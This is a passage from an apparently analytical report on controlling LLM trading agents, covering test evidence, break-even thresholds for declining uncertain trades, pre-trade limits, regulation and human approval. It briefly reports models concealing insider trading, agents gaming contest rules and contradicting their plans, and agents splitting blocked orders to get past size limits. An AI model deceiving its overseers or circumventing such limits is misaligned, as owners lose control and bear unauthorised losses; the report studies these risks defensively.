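Later models have behaved similarly. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reused the scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trading. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti et al., 2024) asked twelve models to play the head of a financial firm that could use customers' money to pay its debts. Their willingness to do so varied widely and was affected by the expected profit and the regulations in the scenario. None of these tests used a model from 2026, so they are weak evidence about the agents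 that brokers now connect.

Some evidence also comes from real trading. In a contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures without human intervention. According to the summary by Naja and colleagues, some agents contradicted their own written plans and gamed the rules in one version of the set-up. Nof1 cautioned that the first season was short and that small changes to the prompt affected the results.

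### What paper, live and historical tests can show

Paper trading is good enough to test most position limits. A researcher can tell whether an order would take SOL above 15% of an account from just the price, the holdings and the order itself. Paper trading is much less informative about losses, because a simulated stop fills at or near the market price, while a real one may fill far below it in a thin order book. Of Hygentra's 2,627 positions, 2,144 were simulated, so its figures for losses beyond the stop are probably lower than real trading would have produced.

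Live orders include these costs, but Hygentra's agents placed them for only 38 days, opening 483 positions, and the stops were off for 13 of those days. Naja and colleagues combine simulated and real positions in their main results, so the 97.5% doesn't measure how well stops worked in the live market alone.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) has a far larger live record, covering six months and thousands of agents that traded their users' money. It found no sign that the agents could predict price direction. It concentrates on users' settings, prompt templates and order handling because these vary most between agents in real use. The same model may therefore keep to a limit on one platform and break it on another, and a pass rate measured on one set-up does not apply to another.

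Tests on historical data can repeat the same crash with many models, which live trading cannot do. However, other traders in the data cannot respond to the agent's orders. This was true of Wang's test, although it added an estimated cost for each order's effect on the price. The models may also have learned about the period in training. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about how individual shares had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, although this knowledge did not improve its trading. Many published studies also leave out basic information. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 came with an account of how orders were filled.

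### How little of the evidence comes from volatile markets

Owners most need limits to hold when prices move violently, but the data include few such days. The test by Zhao and colleagues lasted 30 days. In the 2020 crash that Wang replayed, the market fell for 23 trading days, so an agent that decided every fifth day made only four or five decisions between the peak and the low. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) simulated sudden price jumps and disappearing liquidity, but its sessions lasted 12 minutes.

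Hygentra's study classed 34 of 208 days as highly volatile. Even if an agent had broken no limits on those days, it could still have an 8% chance of a breach on any volatile day, or about one breach every 12 such days. If each day were an independent test, about one agent in twenty with that failure rate would get through all 34 without a breach. The true uncertainty is greater because volatile days come in clusters, and 20 of the 34 were falling days in February.

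The three days with the largest price moves are missing. Bitcoin's biggest daily move in the period was a 14.0% fall on 5 February, a week before the agents made their first trade. The next two largest were rises on 19 and 21 August, when the stops were switched off.

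## The cost of a missed trade against the loss from an unauthorised one

An owner with little evidence of how an agent behaves in a violent market can still decide in advance what it should do when it is unsure whether a trade is allowed. One answer is that it should not trade. The argument for this has three premises:

- Declining a trade costs the owner at most the gain the trade would have made.
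- An unauthorised trade can lose more than the owner agreed to risk.
- In an abnormal market, a system cannot reliably tell whether a trade is authorised.

If all three are true, then when it is unclear whether a trade is authorised, declining it loses little and making it may lose a great deal. This argument works well for orders that open a new position but badly for orders that close or protect an existing one, because the account can keep losing money while the system declines to act.

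### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an order is unauthorised, g the expected gain if it is authorised, and L the expected loss if it is not. Declining the order earns nothing. Sending it has an expected value of

(1 − p) × g − p × L

which is positive only if

p < g / (g + L)

The earlier put spread, with strikes of $100 and $95 and a credit of $1 a share, can gain at most $100 and lose at most $400 per contract. The table uses these maximums for g and L, and assumes the credit is still $100 when the protective put is missing.

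| | Put spread | Uncovered put |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum gain | $100 | $100 |
| Maximum loss | $400 | $9,900 |
| Trade only if p is below | 20% | 1% |
| Good trades worth declining to avoid one bad one | up to 4 | up to 99 |

An agent that is 95% sure of its authority should therefore sell the spread and decline the uncovered put. Simple division gives the thresholds without the formula. For the spread, divide the $1 credit by the $5 between the strikes, and for the uncovered put, divide the credit by the $100 strike. A trader who leaves out the protective put collects a larger credit, but even at $3 a share the threshold would be 3%, far below the spread's 20%.

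The formula comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer examined how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without certainty. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), give this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. If B is the $100 gain and H is the $400 loss, the agent must be at least 80% sure that the trade is authorised, which is the same as a 20% limit on doubt.

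*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for language models that answer questions. It suggests telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The deduction is 4 points at a threshold of 80% and 99 points at 99%, the same ratios of loss to gain as in the table.

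### When a loss has no ceiling

Short sales of shares have no maximum loss, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales warns. The *Key Information Document* from OCC, the clearing house for US listed options, gives the same warning about uncovered calls. Losses on uncovered puts and on shares bought are limited, although they can exceed the owner's own money. A buyer of commodity futures can lose more than the purchase price, because the price can fall below zero. Someone who bought oil futures at $2.50 a barrel on 20 April 2020 and held them to settlement lost $40.13 a barrel, or 16 times the purchase price.

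The possibility of unlimited losses is a weaker argument for caution than it may appear, because L is an average over everything that might happen and can be finite even when the maximum loss is not. If L were infinite, the threshold would be zero and no system could ever sell a share short, since no system is completely certain of its authority. An owner who lets an agent sell short has to estimate L, and the estimate depends heavily on rare events.

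Those events do not have to be very extreme. Wang and Saxena cite a human-run fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might also owe their broker money. Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored, 13 could reach an unlimited loss, including six of the eight broker-run interfaces.

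Rare losses also made up most of the total for one of the two groups of agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. These agents traded crypto and other perpetual futures at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Only 205 of their 6,400 closed positions (3.2%) ended in forced liquidation, but those 205 accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Most samples of a few dozen trades would contain at most two liquidations, so an owner who estimated L from such a sample could easily be wrong by a large factor.

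### What the simple formula leaves out

The 20% and 1% thresholds are based on the most each trade could gain or lose, not on averages. A put seller rarely loses the full $9,900, because the share would have to become worthless. An option sold at a fair price has an expected profit close to zero, whether or not the owner authorised the sale. On average, then, an unauthorised trade at a fair price may cost the owner little more than the expense of closing it, but the owner's larger complaint is that they carried a risk they never chose.

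Two real cases give a rough idea of the average loss. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. If an authorised order earned 0.1% on average, the thresholds would be 1.4% and 2.9% respectively. Both firms' orders were large enough to move prices against them, so a small mistaken order in a liquid share would usually cost less and have a higher threshold.

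The formula also treats each order separately, although one fault can trigger many. Knight lost an average of about $115 on each of its 4 million executions. A check that compared $115 with the profit on a customer's order might have let them all through. If a fault repeats, L has to include all the losses until someone stops the system.

The calculation also assumes that a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. To an owner with $12,000, losing $9,900 is much worse than missing $100 on 99 occasions. Economists often account for this by using the logarithm of wealth, so that halving someone's wealth does as much harm as doubling it does good. On this measure, the owner's threshold for the uncovered put falls from 1% to about 0.5%, while the threshold for the spread falls only from 20% to 19.7%.

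As Djulbegovic and colleagues point out, the medical formula assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on how probable the disease is. That assumption can fail in abnormal markets, where the same sharp price move can make a position record out of date, which raises p, and make the resulting mistake more expensive, which raises L. Suppose that on a calm day p is 5%, g is $100 and L is $400. In a crash, p doubles to 10% and L quadruples to $1,600. The higher L lowers the threshold from 20% to 5.9%, so a system that still used the calm-day threshold would send an order it should decline.

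### How well a system can judge its own doubt

A computer can check many limits with near certainty, even in a crash. For example, a coin's price does not affect whether it is on a closed list. Doubts arise about position sizes when the data may be late, and about purposes that the owner stated in ordinary English. A system needs a rule for these doubts only because it cannot resolve them reliably.

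A low threshold is difficult to apply because small probabilities are difficult to measure. An agent that breaches its mandate on 20% of orders has less than a 5% chance of placing 14 independent orders without a breach. For an agent that breaches on 1% of orders, it takes 299 orders for that chance to fall below 5%. An owner who wants similar evidence about an agent's behaviour in crashes needs 299 orders placed in crashes, and very few agents have such a record.

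Language models adjust to a stated confidence threshold, but not precisely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 39% confidence. When it was given one, each extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. Excess caution is the safer error for an uncovered put. But these tests involved answering questions, and a trading agent that is right about a company can still misjudge which trades the agent's owner permits.

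The agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* did not adjust their leverage to market volatility. The researchers sorted the 6,400 positions into six groups by volatility. Median leverage was 5:1 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The rate of forced liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Prompts that asked agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation did not help. Agents stated this distance for 45% of new positions, and 5.8% of those ended in liquidation, against 1.2% of the others. The researchers attribute this to agents tending to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

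The same researchers tested whether a small language model could spot dangerous trades from the information the trading agent had seen. The model added nothing to a simpler statistical forecast before the order appeared in the text, but it did slightly better than the forecast once it could read the order. When each method flagged the riskiest 10% of trades, the language model caught 71 of the 205 liquidations and the forecast caught 57. The researchers call the result provisional, and a liquidation is not the same as a breach of the mandate. Still, the result suggests that a system should assess its uncertainty after it has written the order, when the size, direction and instrument are fixed.

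About eight of every nine flagged trades were false alarms. A check of that accuracy would decline about eight good trades for every bad one it stopped. By the ratios in the table, that is too many for put spreads, where it is worth declining up to four good trades to avoid a bad one, but well below the limit of 99 for uncovered puts.

### Refusal as the default

Under fail-safe defaults, a related principle in computer security, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and credited the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Levchenko (2017) reprints the passage in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

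Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that users complain when the rules mistakenly block something legitimate, so the designer soon finds the error, but perhaps nobody notices when the rules fail to forbid something harmful. Hygentra's 165 positions in XRP and litecoin fit this pattern. If the engine had wrongly refused a coin on the list, the missing trades would probably have been easier to spot.

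The principle supports lists of permitted instruments and limits that apply unless the owner lifts them. It applies less well to a system that already holds positions. If a computer refuses to open a file, the user can fix the permission and try again with the file unchanged, but a share's price can halve while the owner works out why the system refused to sell.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a separate argument for delay that does not depend on anyone breaking a rule. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects that a firm cannot undo once it has paid for them. Their 1982 working paper opens with a proposed canal through the Everglades. Building the canal would do permanent damage, whereas a government that postpones it can still build it later. Building also gives up the chance to learn more first, so the government should build only if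 the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

In the simplest version of their model, the project's value fluctuates at random with no upward or downward trend. The firm should invest once the value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b is the positive solution of

½ × σ² × b × (b − 1) = r

Here σ is the annual volatility of the project's value and r is the interest rate. If r is 2% and σ is about 14%, so σ² is 0.02, b is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility doubles to 28%, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. Waiting is more valuable in a volatile market because the firm can still profit from a rise and can decline to invest after a fall.

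A filled order is hard to reverse, like the canal, when the order book is thin, because selling again would be expensive. In a liquid share, the owner can reverse the trade within seconds at little cost, and McDonald and Siegel note that waiting has no value if the investor can always recover the cost. They also assume that the opportunity lasts indefinitely or until an unpredictable event ends it, while a trading opportunity may last less than a second. They warn that higher volatility can have the opposite effect if investors dislike risk.

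Waiting also has to bring useful information. Dixit and Pindyck's (1994) investment textbook describes the benefit of waiting as better, but never complete, information. An agent that pauses until the broker confirms its last fill learns how many shares it owns and can then check the next order properly. If it pauses because the market is volatile, it may learn nothing about its mandate, however long it waits. The theory therefore favours a pause with a definite end, such as the arrival of a position report, over an open-ended halt.

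Sometimes a system can use the delay to ask the owner. The 1980 medical paper handles a similar choice with two thresholds, between which the doctor should order a test before deciding. Suppose the owner always answers correctly, and the delay costs c in missed profit. Asking is better than trading at once if p × L is more than c, and better than declining if (1 − p) × g is more than c. If the delay costs $10, an agent considering the put spread should trade if p is below 2.5%, ask if it is between 2.5% and 90%, and decline if it is above 90%. For the uncovered put, it should start asking at 0.1%.

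The range in which asking makes sense shrinks as delay becomes more expensive. For the spread, that range disappears once delay costs $80, because the agent then does better by choosing for itself. A crash can make delay this expensive just when the agent has most reason to ask. An owner who is asleep or gets dozens of requests an hour will also give worse answers than the calculation assumes, as Citigroup's experience with pop-up warnings suggests.

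### When declining is the expensive choice

When an account already holds a risky position, a missed trade can cost more than the missed gain, because doing nothing can leave the account worse off.

Suppose an account holds the uncovered put because the order for the protective put failed. The agent could now buy the protective put for $200 but is unsure whether it has the authority. If the share became worthless, the protective put would pay $9,500, leaving the owner up to $9,300 better off. If the owner did not want it, they would lose at most $200. The formula gives a threshold of 9,300/(9,300 + 200), or 98%, so the agent should buy unless it is more than 98% sure that it lacks the authority. An agent that should open the uncovered put only if it is 99% sure of its authority should therefore buy the protective put even if it is 90% sure that it lacks the authority.

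A missed exit can be expensive, as it was for Interactive Brokers customers who could not sell their oil contracts below zero. According to the CFTC, the broker compensated those who held the contracts to settlement and had been logged in at some time between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m., while the price was negative. It offered them the difference between zero and the settlement price of minus $37.63 a barrel, or $37,630 on a 1,000-barrel contract. A short seller who cannot buy back shares is in a worse position, because the potential loss has no limit.

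Nasdaq's *Special Statement for Uncovered Option Writers* warns that if a customer misses a margin payment, the broker may sell positions in the account "with little or no prior notice". An agent that declines to sell shares to raise cash may therefore leave the broker to choose what to sell, perhaps the shares the owner most wanted to keep. Nasdaq also warns that if the options market closes, sellers cannot close their positions and stay liable until the option expires or the buyer exercises it.

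Failing to sell was also expensive for the agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Within a day of opening, 43% of positions were up at least 3%, but almost half of those ended at a loss. The researchers estimate that closing each position at a set profit or loss would have improved the result by 0.39% per position.

A better rule is that, when there is doubt, a system may reduce risk but should not add to it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out. A trading system can similarly refuse new positions when its data look wrong but still accept orders that close existing ones.

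The system has to identify which orders reduce risk, and this can be difficult. Suppose an agent owns 50 shares and sells them, but the confirmation is late. Its records still show the 50 shares, so it sells another 50. The second sale looks like an exit, but it leaves the account 50 shares short, with no limit on the potential loss. Similarly, selling futures against a portfolio of shares reduces risk while the account holds the shares, but creates a new bet if someone has already sold them. The broker's current record of the account should therefore determine whether an order counts as an exit. If that record is also late, cancelling open orders is usually safer than sending more, although cancelling a stop order removes protection.

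The owner should also put the exception in the mandate. In the earlier example, an agent had to break a cap on order size to sell a share before the company's results. A mandate that capped only purchases would have avoided the conflict. Even then, the owner may want to set a worst acceptable price for exits, since selling everything into an almost empty order book can cost more than waiting a few minutes.

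### Many small missed gains

A firm that sends thousands of orders a day could lose a lot by declining too many of them. The formula accounts for this through g, but only if the system estimates p fairly. If its estimates are always too cautious, the system will keep declining good trades, and its owner will never see the gains it missed.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 put spreads a year, of which 10 are unauthorised. Each authorised spread earns $100 and each unauthorised one loses $400, so the account makes $95,000 without a check. A check that stops all 10 unauthorised trades but also refuses 100 authorised ones reduces this to $89,000, so the owner would do better without it. If the trades were instead uncovered puts, and each unauthorised one lost $9,900, the account would make nothing without the check and $89,000 with it. The objection therefore holds for trades with small, capped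 losses, but not for those where a single mistake can wipe out the gains from 99 others.

Caution can be costly for trading agents. *TrustTrade* (2026) tested agents that could invest part of their money at a time. For two models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, this reduced the return from 29.6% to 12.5% and the largest peak-to-trough fall from 12.1% to 5.0%. Both figures fell by nearly 60%, about what one would expect from making every position smaller, so the agents did not get more return per unit of risk.

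The objection also depends on the system having gains to miss. The perpetual-futures agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* lost $217,000 in total between 8 June and 26 July, mostly in simulated money, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. For agents like these, g is negative on average, so turning down trades at random would have reduced their losses. An owner should want evidence that an agent can make money before worrying much about the trades it declines.

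### Duties to clients

A broker handling a customer's order has less freedom to decline a trade than a fund that trades only its own money, which can decline any trade. FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule for US brokers, requires a firm to make every effort to execute a marketable customer order "fully and promptly". A marketable order is one that could trade immediately at current prices. A broker whose software refused such orders whenever the market became volatile would probably break the rule.

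The duty of prompt execution applies to orders the customer has placed, which answers much of the objection. A broker does not serve a customer by executing an order the customer never authorised. FINRA explains in *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) that the duty derives partly from agency law, which requires an agent to act in the principal's interest. The rule also leaves room for reasonable checks, since FINRA deliberately set no fixed time for "prompt" execution so that the standard could cover all the relevant circumstances.

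Some genuine orders look suspicious. If a customer urgently wants to sell during a crash and the broker's software flags the order's size as a typing error, a refusal could cost the customer thousands of dollars. A warning in the account agreement may not protect the broker. In the 2026 notice, FINRA repeats its view that disclosures do not excuse unfair handling of orders in extreme markets, and asks whether brokers need more guidance on such conditions. The comment period ended on 25 September. A broker can reduce the risk by contacting the customer quickly and by applying stricter checks to orders that open positions than to those that close them.

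### If every system stops

A rule that suits one firm can do harm if all firms follow it. When many systems stop trading together, as they did in the 2010 flash crash, those that still need to sell find few buyers. Under the square-root law, halving the day's volume makes the same order move the price 41% further, and the law probably understates the effect when almost everyone has stopped trading. Higher exit costs raise L for every firm still trading and so lower its threshold. Some then withdraw too, thinning the market further.

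A firm can fear losses without doubting its authority to trade. A market maker with a clear mandate and reliable data has a low p even in a crash, so it has no reason under this argument to leave the market. A firm that doubts its data can trade in smaller sizes, which reduces L without removing all its orders. Unauthorised orders also use up liquidity, as when Citigroup's mistaken sale took bids that other sellers could have used.

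A firm that withdraws from the market imposes a cost on other traders and has no financial reason to take that cost into account. Staying in the market with bad data would not help them either. Market-wide rules, such as circuit breakers that give all firms time to check their systems at once, suit the problem better than asking each firm to take more risk.

### Losses that fall on someone else

Limited liability and forced liquidation can cap the owner's loss even when the position's potential loss is unlimited. A company's shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a broker that closes a position as the margin runs out may stop the loss near the amount in the account. "Unlimited loss" therefore seems to be an exaggeration for most owners.

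However, a cap on one party's loss often shifts the rest of the loss to another. Suppose the owner of the uncovered put has $5,000 in the account and cannot pay more. If the share becomes worthless, the owner loses $5,000 and the broker has to pay the other $4,900. An owner who counts only their own loss would calculate a threshold of 100/(100 + 5,000), about 2%, twice the threshold based on the full loss. The owner can therefore rationally accept a trade that is bad for the owner and broker together.

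Something similar happened when the oil price went negative. Finance Magnates' *As US Oil Prices Turn Negative, How Did Brokers Respond?* reported that Interactive Brokers took a provisional loss of about $88 million after paying clearing houses what its customers owed. The compensation the CFTC describes included forgiving customers' unsecured debts, so the broker bore some of the losses its customers would otherwise have borne.

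An owner also cannot rely on the liquidation level to cap the loss, because a forced sale can fill far below it. The 290 clients of the gas-options fund still faced possible debts even though their brokers could close their positions. A dedicated account that holds only the money the owner puts in, and can only buy shares and options, is much safer, because those purchases cannot lose more than they cost. An unauthorised trade can still lose everything in the account, but the owner has chosen that amount in advance.

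## Limits on orders and ways to stop a system

A dedicated account can limit the loss from an unauthorised trade to the money in the account, but few owners would accept losing all of it. Pre-trade limits block unwanted orders before they reach the market, and a kill switch stops the trading system if such orders get through anyway. Neither is reliable if the trading system can change or bypass it. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena found that just over half of the systems that let language models place options orders had no pre-trade limit enforced outside the model.

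### The checks an order meets

Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into an account and lets an agent trade the shares of 20 named companies and buy or sell put spreads on them. The agent prepares to buy 100 shares of one company, whose shares last traded at $40.

The software first checks that the instrument is on the owner's list of permitted instruments. For options, the list has to name the permitted structures as well as the companies. Otherwise an uncovered put on a permitted company would pass.

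A price band rejects orders too far from a reference price, usually that of the last trade. With a 3% band and a reference price of $40, the agent can pay up to $41.20. A market order has no price to compare with the band, so the software must either estimate the fill from the order book or turn the order into a limit order at $41.20. The limit order is safer because it still caps the price if the book changes before the order arrives.

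The size check should cap both the value of an order and the number of shares. If a faulty data feed shows a $40 share at $0.40, an order for 10,000 shares seems to cost $4,000 and passes a $5,000 cap, although it would really cost $400,000. A separate cap of 500 shares would block the order.

The exposure check adds the new order to the shares in the account and the orders that have not filled. Nobody knows which open orders will fill, so the check has to allow for the worst case in each direction:

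highest position = shares held + all open buy orders

lowest position = shares held − all open sell orders

An account with 100 shares, open orders to buy 50 and open orders to sell 80 could end up with between 20 and 150 shares, so the software must count open orders when it checks a position limit. It must count new orders as soon as it approves them. Suppose the cap is $10,000 in any one company, the account holds $6,000, and the agent sends two $3,000 buy orders at the same time. If the software checks each order against only the $6,000 already held, both pass and the position reaches $12,000. If it reserves $3,000 for the first order before checking the second, the second fails.

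The next check calculates the most an order can lose. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers do this for the whole order and for each leg alone, and reject any order whose loss has no limit or exceeds the account's cap. Checking each leg guards against the half-filled spread described earlier, and against an agent that closes the bought leg first. Taken literally, though, a per-leg test would reject every put spread, since the sold put alone could lose $9,900. One of the surveyed projects, alpaca-options-agent, avoids half-filled spreads by sending each spread as a single order, so one leg cannot fill without the other. The broker can stop an agent from closing the bought leg first by refusing to sell that put while the sold put is still open. A daily loss limit covers the whole account. Once the account has lost, say, $1,000 since the morning, the software accepts only orders that reduce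 its positions.

A rate check counts how many orders the agent sends per second or minute. It catches repeated orders that would each pass a check individually. Grok 4.20, for example, made 1,363 near-identical requests in one response, which might have led to such orders. Cancellations need a separate allowance so that a system that has reached its limit can still withdraw its orders.

Human approval should come last, after the software's checks, so that the person sees the exact order that will go to the market and spends no time on orders the software would reject.

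### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, most of these checks fall under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and first enforced against Knight Capital. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers brokers with direct access to trading venues, whether a trader types the order or a program generates it. The EU equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

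| Check | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Block securities the broker or customer may not trade | Block instruments the trader has no permission to trade |
| Price | Reject orders outside set price limits | Price bands for single orders and over a period |
| Order size | Reject orders outside set size limits | Maximum value and maximum volume |
| Total exposure | A credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for the broker | Market and credit risk limits, with every sent order counted immediately |
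| Maximum loss on an order | No separate check | No separate check |
| Order rate | Reject apparent duplicates | Limits on messages and on repeated executions |
| Human approval | Not required for each order | Required to release a blocked order |

The US rule, set out in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer's promise to run its own checks is not enough. The broker chooses the thresholds but must be able to explain them, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

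Rule 15c3-5 protects brokers and markets, but does much less to enforce a customer's mandate. If the owner in the example forbids bank shares and the agent buys $4,000 of shares in a bank, the order is small, affordable and sensibly priced, so it can pass every check the rule requires. If the customer's broker reaches exchanges only through a second broker, SEC staff apply the rule to the second broker, whose credit threshold covers the first broker as a whole. The rule then doesn't require either broker to set a threshold for the individual customer. The rule also doesn't cover futures contracts.

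Under RTS 6, a firm must set limits before it starts using a new algorithm. These cover the number of instruments and venues, the positions, and the price, value and number of orders. Every year the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also reconcile its own records with those of its brokers and venues, in real time if they supply the data that way. Reconciliation matters for the late confirmations described earlier, which can make an agent buy the same shares twice.

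In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gave national supervisors non-binding guidance on how to apply these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed a review of firms' controls prompted by the 2022 Nordic flash crash. Under the briefing, firms should limit the size of the parent order and of each child order, and check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. This check guards against an algorithm that keeps sending orders in a loop, as Knight's did.

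Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Firms should consider retesting a system after a machine-learning component is retrained or modified. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change. Their annual self-assessment should cover their use of AI, and they must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. When designing pre-trade limits, they should consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals, including those from generative models.

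These duties are hard to meet with a language model that another company runs. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from finance, technology and universities noted that vendors often change their products at short notice. A firm cannot retest a new version before using it if the vendor has already replaced the old one. Asking the agent to explain itself is also not enough, because DeepSeek-V3.2 sold coins in April to correct a breach that had not happened.

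The EU's AI Act, a separate law, does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses can be reviewed each year. The algorithmic trading rules still apply even if a person approves each order because, as ESMA points out, the algorithm has chosen the order's details.

### Warnings, hard blocks and split orders

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can override. A block that the trading desk can override does not count as hard. RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

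Warnings should appear at a lower threshold than hard blocks and take some effort to dismiss. ESMA suggests making the trader re-enter the order's details, which might have helped at Citigroup, where one click dismissed hundreds of warnings. This would not slow down a trading agent, which can re-enter an order instantly. A model may respond sensibly to a warning, but it can also ignore it. For a warning to be effective, the agent's owner should have the broker send it to a person and hold the order until that person answers.

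ESMA also warns against traders who split a blocked order into smaller ones to get it through. An agent may do this without trying to evade the limit. If the software rejects a $12,000 order because the maximum is $5,000, three orders of $4,000 are an obvious way to finish the task. Each order passes the size check, so only a limit on the total can stop the third. The same kind of limit would prevent the earlier example, in which 40 permitted orders added up to $40,000 in one biotechnology share.

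A limit on the total can also fail if it doesn't cover all of the owner's accounts. An owner with accounts at two brokers can set a $10,000 cap at each and still end up with $20,000 of the same share, because neither broker can see the other's records. Software that combines both accounts can apply a single cap, but the agent's orders have to pass through it before they reach either broker.

### Limits in a prompt and limits outside the model

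An owner can write a limit into an agent's prompt or have separate software enforce it. When Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems on 18 safeguards, they gave full credit only for safeguards enforced outside the model by code, configuration or the platform. A safeguard got partial credit if it depended on the model following an instruction, was optional or off by default, or could be cleared by the agent.

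Models do not always follow written limits, with pass rates of 61% to 89% in the spring trading test. Text that an agent reads, such as news or posts, can also change its orders. None of the 26 systems fully authenticated the sources of such text or checked market data against a second source. A limit in the prompt is only one of the texts that can influence the model's orders, but a separate program can reject an oversized order regardless of what the model has read.

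A prompt is still useful for telling an agent the limits, so that it plans orders that will pass, and for purposes that no program can check, but it should not be the only safeguard. The open-source platform lumibot got partial credit on 17 of the 18 safeguards and full credit on none. Another project, tasty-agent, tells the model in a prompt to ask for confirmation, but its order tool sends an order after a single call.

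The survey covered all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems that the researchers found, as well as 16 open-source projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The table shows the main results for each group as counts.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Limit enforced outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
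| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer than 20 stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

A program outside the model enforces a pre-trade limit in 10 of the 22 systems with order access. Another seven have a limit, but the agent can clear or disable it. Only four systems calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before entering a trade, and five combine monitoring with a kill switch. No system fully enforces a safeguard for stressed markets.

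The most common limit caps order size, which is not enough for options. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have such a cap. A one-contract limit reduces the damage from an uncovered call, but the potential loss on that contract is still unbounded.

Three broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull, can sell uncovered options with no confirmation step and no limit enforced outside the model. Webull wrote checks on order value and quantity, but its code for validating option orders never uses them. Knight's $2 million limit failed for a similar reason. Customers should ask which orders a broker's advertised risk controls cover.

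The best-protected systems had few users. Two projects with at most three stars enforced eight safeguards each, while no broker interface enforced more than three. One of the two, alpaca-options-agent, runs fixed risk checks first, and the model can then only reject trades that have passed. This makes the model less flexible but prevents it from creating an order that the checks have not approved.

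Wang and Saxena scored public documents and code, so they may have missed controls that a company keeps private. They also counted documented controls that a user may have switched off, as Hygentra's staff did by accident with their stops. They chose the nine least-starred projects for variety of design, so the six limits in that group don't show that small projects usually have them. The broker figures are more informative because they cover every interface the researchers found.

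### Human approval

Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one, but it is off by default, a setting can remove it, or the agent can complete it. Only three of the 26 systems require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration.

Two of these three are the interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation. The count of three may already be out of date, because Interactive Brokers also advertises the autonomous mode described earlier, which skips approval. Both interfaces still allow unbounded loss, since the agent can draft any order that the account's permissions allow, including an uncovered call. Wang and Saxena point out that a put spread without its protective leg looks like a routine order that brings in money to the customer approving it. A tired customer could easily overlook the missing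 leg.

They recommend that the confirmation show the broker's calculation of the maximum loss, apply only to that exact order, and reach the customer through a channel the agent does not control. A message such as "Most you can lose: $9,900" is much easier to judge than the strike prices of two options. For an uncovered call, the message would have to show that the potential loss is unlimited.

Better messages do not reduce the number of orders a person has to approve. If an agent sends 200 orders a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the market may have moved before each answer. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. Approval works better when only some orders need it, such as unusually large orders, orders in a new instrument or any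 sale of options. The automatic limits then have to be good enough to control the other orders without a person.

### What the checks cost

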